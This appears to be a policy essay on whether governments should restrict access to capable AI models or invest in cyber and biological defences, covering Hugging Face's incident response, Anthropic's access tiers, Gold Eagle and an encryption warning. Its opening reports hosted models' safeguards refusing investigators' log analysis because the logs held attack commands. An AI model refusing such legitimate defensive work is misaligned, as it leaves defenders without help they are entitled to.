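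The company then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Most had failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the investigators had to pick out the few that had done damage. They first tried leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The safeguards blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the logs left its systems. The company reconstructed the attack in hours, work that it says usually takes days.

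GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on narrow hacking tasks, but it was good enough for this job. Defenders evidently don't always need a frontier model, and a weaker model that does the task is more useful to them than a stronger one that refuses. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack, though it said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The advice is sound for a technology company with its own chips, but most small organisations have neither the hardware nor the staff to follow it.

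Anthropic has since allowed defenders to apply for access with fewer safeguards for incident response. A company would need to apply in advance, because even the two-day target for a decision is too long to wait during a break-in. Defense Access, the lowest tier, also leaves most filters for offensive work in place. The Hacker News reports that when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. Because the test covered only attacks, it does not show how often the filters would still block defensive work such as reading logs.

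The US government has tried to help a wider group through a clearing house for software flaws called Gold Eagle. In July 2026 it announced that the project was already operating, led by the Treasury with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Gold Eagle is meant to use AI to help companies, infrastructure operators and the government find, prioritise and patch flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source software providers also take part. In principle, a clearing house could spare maintainers duplicate reports when several companies find the same flaw. It could also tell users of unsupported software about patches that others have written.

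Gold Eagle depends on companies sharing what they find. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, who thought persuading them could be one of its biggest challenges. The government gave companies little guidance at first. At the end of July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found none on how to take part, how the government would keep submissions confidential or how it would set priorities. Companies have good reason to ask how the government will protect a central list of unrepaired flaws, since such a list is an attractive target, as the theft of the NSA's exploits showed.

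### The encryption warning of December 2026

Officials can also prompt defenders to act on a discovery without telling them what it is. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption now in use. They said the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *AI advances could threaten the encryption protecting your data* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that major technology companies joined the call for stronger encryption.

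In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. The agency did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and the government had never approved them for these networks. For operators who could not upgrade immediately, the NSA suggested stronger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the unpublished discoveries are separate from the results Anthropic had published a few days earlier on lattice cryptography, a basis for some of the new standards.

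The warning gave defenders a reason to start work without giving attackers a practical method of attack. If the companies had published the method, anyone with enough computing power could have used it while most systems still had the old encryption. But without the method, a bank or hospital cannot judge which of its systems are most at risk, or whether the new danger justifies delaying other repairs, so it has to trust the agencies about the urgency. Other researchers also learned from the warning that there was something to find.

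Defenders will need a long time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, and some organisations will have to replace hardware. An executive order that President Trump signed in June requires agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum methods by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures, and to finish the switch by 2035. The pilot project has until the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Seven months of secrecy, about as long as Mythos Preview stayed ahead of open-weight models, would be enough for only a small part of this work.

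The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now so that they can read them once they have the means. It is already too late to protect the copies they hold, because new encryption only protects messages sent after the switch. Switching sooner would still leave fewer such messages for them to collect.

It is also unclear how many people know about the weaknesses. The agencies referred to several AI companies but did not say whether the companies had found the same weaknesses independently. If they had, a foreign developer with a similarly capable model could probably find them too, years before the 2030 deadline.

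## The argument for investing in defences instead

For the switch to new encryption, an early start matters more than a longer secret. Several writers on AI policy think much the same about dangerous AI abilities in general. They argue that governments should put most of their effort into defences:

1. Dangerous abilities spread from the best models to widely available ones within months.
2. Stopping the spread would take ever more intrusive controls.
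3. Defences work whoever the attacker is and wherever the model came from.

Therefore, most of the effort should go into defences.

All three premises are at least partly empirical. The evidence for rapid spread is good for hacking, where AISI found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, but weaker for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on both biology and hacking tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. But a written test can't show how much a model would help somebody in a laboratory.

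The claim about intrusive controls is a forecast. The falling cost of any given level of ability and the American experience with supercomputers both support it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government that really wanted to deny access would restrict open-weight models, then license hosted ones, and perhaps eventually control what researchers may publish. Events in 2026 fit this only partly. The US government forced two models off the market, but it lifted the order within three weeks and later deleted its export-control entry for model weights. Apart from the rules on chips, controls did not keep tightening, and abilities kept spreading.

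The premise about defences is the weakest. A repair protects against criminals and spies alike, but only on machines whose owners have installed it. By November, maintainers had repaired just 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

The argument also depends on restrictions and defences competing for the same resources, but the money for them mostly comes from different people. AI companies and the customers they turn away bear the cost of restrictions, while taxpayers and the owners of vulnerable systems pay for defences. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, hospitals would not have had more money to hire technicians. Restrictions and defences do compete for the attention of legislators and officials.

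### Using the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During the buffer, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She values the present arrangement, in which companies keep the most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also supports limited efforts to lengthen the delay, but objects to making it the goal to deny access indefinitely.

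A buffer can also start earlier if defenders act on forecasts. If forecasters predict an ability four months before any model has it, and open-weight models match it seven months after the first model does, defenders have 11 months to prepare instead of seven. For this reason, Toner welcomes trials in which companies measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025, she thought the evidence was already clear enough to start preparing for models that help novices create known pathogens.

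Toner's list of preparations goes well beyond using good AI against bad AI. Against hacking, it includes training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert in security or biology and offers the list only as a sketch.

Bernardi and colleagues provide a more systematic way to find such measures. They divide the path from an AI ability to its damage into stages and look for something to do at each one after the ability has spread. In the case of an attack on a water company:

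- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt, for example through agreements between countries to track down and prosecute attackers.
- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, for example by repairing flaws or sharing warnings between companies.
- Remedy limits the damage of a successful attack, for example with spare equipment, rehearsed repairs and compensation.

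Remedies, which limit the harm an attack causes, are easy to neglect in a debate about finding and patching flaws. A hospital with backup power can keep its equipment running after an attack on the electricity grid, even if defenders never found the flaw that the attackers used. Avoidance, such as deterring attackers with the threat of prosecution, is less dependable, because that threat does little against a gang whose own government protects it.

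Bernardi and colleagues present these measures as a complement to restrictions and recommend staged release because it gives society time to adapt. They also warn that adaptation can be slow even when people understand the danger. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely known.

### One choke point or many defences

Kapoor and Narayanan are more critical of restrictions than Toner. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June order against Anthropic arguably did all three.

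The main practical objection from advocates of defence is that denial can fail all at once. It depends solely on restricting access to capable models, and a single discovery that makes training much cheaper could give everyone access. A country that had relied on denial and neglected its defences would then suffer more than one that had expected such models to spread. If a country has many separate defences, the others remain in place when one fails.

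The historical example for this argument is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers could take down major shopping sites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at issuing patches. Nobody restricted access to computers in response. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that search for flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

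The comparison with the older tools is helpful but incomplete, because most of them find faults in a program and leave a skilled person to turn those faults into attacks, whereas Mythos Preview could do both. Defenders also have no special access to open-source software, since attackers can read the same code. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will not be smooth and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

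### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. They think a dual-use technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it helps attackers more, they consider restrictions debatable when the damage stays local, but want governments to limit its spread when the damage could be catastrophic.

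Hendrycks and colleagues put AI that can help create biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure in the last group. A pathogen multiplies by itself and can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure. Infrastructure has "patch lag", in which known flaws stay open for years or even decades. Some systems can't stop running for an update, some need old software to work with other equipment, and some run programs whose makers have gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated software such as Google Chrome is much easier to defend.

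They propose three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale and perhaps a feature that disables a chip moved to a forbidden country. AI companies would protect their model weights and research from theft. The companies would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter the models' inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need fewer safeguards.

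Hendrycks and colleagues want these controls to stop terrorists and small pariah states, not China. They think it is implausible to secure model weights against a superpower, and that trying would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. So their plan does not fail just because a major state can match the most capable models within months.

Publishing a model's weights is a much bigger problem for restricting access, because a terrorist can then download what a superpower's companies have built. Filters and identity checks protect only hosted models. Keeping track of chips can slow the training of new models, but Toner considers it useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. They reason that China and the United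 States could cooperate because both fear terrorists, just as rival powers have cooperated before to secure nuclear material. Without such an agreement, one developer that publishes a sufficiently capable model can undo the efforts of all the others.

Another criticism of relying on defences is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos calls this overstated. Both have a point, depending on the defence. A hospital that must respond to each new tactic will fall behind. A hospital with tested backups can restore its files whichever tactic was used to lock them, though backups won't help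 if the gang also threatens to publish patients' records.

### What defences exist and what they cost

Software repair is the best-documented area. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for systems that find and patch flaws automatically. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That is cheap, but the organisers also supplied the means of checking the patches. In ordinary open-source projects, volunteers have to check them, which has been one of the main causes of delay.

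Hospitals need tools made for their own equipment. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes UPGRADE, a programme of more than $40 million by the American health research agency ARPA-H to develop automated ways to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is building software replicas of whole hospitals, so that engineers can check whether a patch breaks something before they install it in a working hospital.

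Safer programming languages prevent some flaws from arising. Many serious flaws let a program read or write computer memory that it shouldn't, and languages such as Rust rule out most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that such errors had fallen from 76% of the flaws in its Android system in 2019 to 24%, largely because its engineers wrote new code in safer languages. Developers can adopt these languages without warning about a particular AI model, but even Google took five years to achieve that reduction.

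Small organisations often need people more than tools. In McKay (2026), *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, the researcher James Lewis describes local American water utilities with about 12 employees, one of whom "does cybersecurity in his spare time". Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside the staff of such organisations. They also suggest giving better AI tools to the security firms and cloud companies that already serve many customers, so that a utility could benefit without having to run anything new itself.

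In biology, the most targeted defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The company making the DNA compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before filling the order. Nouri proposes adding an AI model that also flags unusual combinations. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon also wants checks on people who seek access to advanced synthesis tools. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, since a terrorist will look for one that doesn't.

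Both sides of this debate draw on DNA screening. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan count it as resilience, while Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a model for AI safeguards. Screening is itself a choke point, and a more durable one than access to AI models, because a terrorist can download a model but not a physical strand of DNA.

Other biological defences help even if nobody stops the attacker. Disease monitoring can reveal an outbreak sooner, protective equipment reduces infections before anyone has identified the pathogen, and spare vaccine factories shorten the wait for doses. Neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan estimate what a full programme would cost. Kapoor and Narayanan say it would be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation. That is plausible if they mean it would interfere less with research and business, but much less clear if they mean it would require less public spending.

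### What governments have funded

American spending on shared cyber defences has mostly fallen. McKay reports that CISA has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump. The administration asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, and Congress agreed to cut about $300 million. The proposal for 2027 would leave the agency with roughly $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) puts the proposed reduction at $700 million, presumably against a different baseline, and says it could require another 900 layoffs.

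In late August CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators. It said the services were redundant, and its acting director has promised hundreds of new hires. But the timing was poor, because the government had announced its clearing house for software flaws only a month earlier, and many small operators have nobody to act on the clearing house's warnings.

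Local governments face similar uncertainty. A federal programme created in 2021 gives states cybersecurity grants and requires them to pass at least 80% on to local services. In June, associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million a year, and bills in both houses would renew the programme through 2033 (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026). Technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, citing faster, AI-powered attacks (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). Experts expect the new Democratic majority to revive grants for struggling utilities after it takes over in January (Geller, *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress*, 2026).

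Even the full request would be modest. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including school and water districts. Eighty per cent of $300 million would give each one about $2,700 a year, which might pay for a few days of an outside expert's time. States can get more from the money by buying services that many towns share, but they still could not give each town a security specialist.

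Sharing information about threats costs little, but Congress has left its legal basis and funding unsettled too. The law that encourages companies to share this information was due to lapse in the autumn, and a stopgap bill extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. A Senate bill would restore federal money for a centre that helps states and localities with security (GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026)).

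European governments have announced new funding, but not enough to transform the defence of small organisations. In June 2025 the European Commission offered €145.5 million for cybersecurity, including €30 million for hospitals and other healthcare providers. In January 2026 Britain announced a plan worth over £210 million to protect government computer systems and public services.

The United States has a mixed record on biological defence. In May 2025 the health department announced a $500 million programme to develop universal vaccines against flu and coronaviruses, the sort of broad protection that Toner recommends. Three months later it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although scientists can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus unusually quickly.

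Kapoor and Narayanan offer a good explanation for such weak support. Resilience needs legislation, steady funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is not very good at these. The president alone can impose a restriction, and it puts the burden on the companies that created the risk. Markets don't fill the gap either. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that security firms have little reason to develop products for hospitals and ports with small budgets and unusual equipment. Everyone who uses an open-source program benefits when somebody repairs it, so each user can leave the cost to others.

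Underfunding is a serious problem for the argument that governments should invest in defences instead of restricting access. A government that gives up restrictions doesn't automatically fund defences, and may end up with neither. But underfunding doesn't justify relying on restrictions alone, because delaying access achieves little if nobody pays for defensive work during the delay.

### Biology is the hardest case

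*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that Mythos was in some ways an easy problem. Mozilla and other companies controlled the software they needed to repair, so a few weeks' lead might have been enough. Developing vaccines, building resilient infrastructure and stockpiling equipment take far longer. If a vaccine factory takes three years to build and a dangerous ability spreads seven months after it first appears, then to finish in time, construction must begin 29 months before any model has the ability.

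That favours early investment, but it also points to a weakness in the adaptation buffer. Few legislators will pay for a factory based on a forecast about models that don't exist yet. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to start anyway, with DNA screening, pathogen monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment, though they consider perfect protection nearly impossible.

Partial defences are also less useful in biology. If defences protect 90% of water companies from an attack, most people still have water. If screening and other barriers stop 90% of attempts to release a contagious pathogen, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. Halving the attempts to five, for instance by denying some would-be attackers a capable model, reduces the chance to 41%. Neither measure is enough alone, and the risk is still high with both.

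Kapoor and Narayanan reply that advice from a model is not enough for an attack, because somebody must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and know from experience how to handle living organisms. The history of jet engines supports their point about experience, since China struggled for decades to build engines from designs it already had. But a terrorist needs a pathogen to work only once, whereas an air force needs engines that work thousands of times. Better AI tutors and automated laboratories could also replace some of the missing experience.

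The case for restricting models is stronger in biology than in hacking. Biological defences take longer to build, so each month of delay does less to help complete them, but it can still prevent attempts during that month. A filter on dangerous biology also blocks fewer legitimate users than a filter on hacking, because every software company needs to try hacking its own products to test them. Virologists are a small group, and AI companies can check who they are.

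### Fast progress and abilities that favour attackers

Toner concedes that her strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, and institutions that could handle one of these might not handle them all. Somebody could also find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She does not claim that her argument covers the risk of people losing control of AI systems, since societies have no experience of adapting to that.

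Fast progress doesn't clearly favour restrictions, however, because rivals that also speed up would reproduce each ability sooner. Restrictions on new models also wouldn't stop a technique that improves old ones. General preparations such as backups, spare equipment and recovery plans are more robust because they don't depend on predicting the next ability.

Some abilities help attackers more than defenders, even at a moderate pace. Finding software flaws may be one of them, since repairs have not kept up with discoveries, as Aspen Digital also observes. The imbalance varies by system. Finding more flaws can make a browser safer if it updates itself, but each flaw found in an industrial controller that nobody can patch increases the risk of attack.

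This suggests restricting particular functions rather than whole models. Most defenders can do without a tool that writes finished exploits, but they need tools that find flaws, write patches and read attack logs. Anthropic's tiers of access roughly follow this division. The restriction protects little once an open-weight model can write exploits as well as the restricted one, so it can only be temporary.

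Policy groups that favour defence sometimes overlook this limit in their proposals. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware rather than uranium and recommends that governments focus on where people use models, through identity checks, monitoring and security controls. These measures are sensible for hosted models, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented computers avoids most of them.

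### Why delay and defence can be complements

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a lockdown in a pandemic. China kept Covid-19 largely out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. If China had used those two years to vaccinate the elderly with better vaccines, many of the people who died would have lived.

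The same interaction appears in Commey's model. The table shows the chance that defenders finish first when a laboratory sets no date for public release and both sides' waiting times are random, as before. It gives results for attackers who need six months on average to find a substitute, and for a stronger restriction that raises the average to 12 months.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers need 6 months | Attackers need 12 months | Gain from the extra delay |
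|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 14% | 25% | 11 points |
| 12 months | 33% | 50% | 17 points |
| 3 months | 67% | 80% | 13 points |

Delay helps slow defenders more if they can repair their systems faster. Cutting their repair time from 36 months to 12 raises the benefit of delay from 11 points to 17. Further delay helps defenders who are already quick less, because most of them would have finished their repairs anyway. Hospitals and utilities are presumably slow, so a government that wants to get more out of restrictions should help them repair their systems faster.

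Ee and Kraprayoon suggest how to use the time. Governments would first choose which defenders to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many sectors share. Laboratories and security firms would then turn AI models into tools that work with the defenders' actual equipment, testing them on software replicas before using them on real systems such as power stations. Governments could promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give firms a reason to develop them. Finally, engineers would help install the tools.

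Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restrictions have drawbacks. Restricting access delays useful products, makes a company's claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. A restriction can still be worthwhile if it runs alongside a programme of defensive work and gives people time to protect systems. That would be easier to judge if the developer or government said at the start which defenders needed the time, what they were supposed to finish, and when it would review the restriction.
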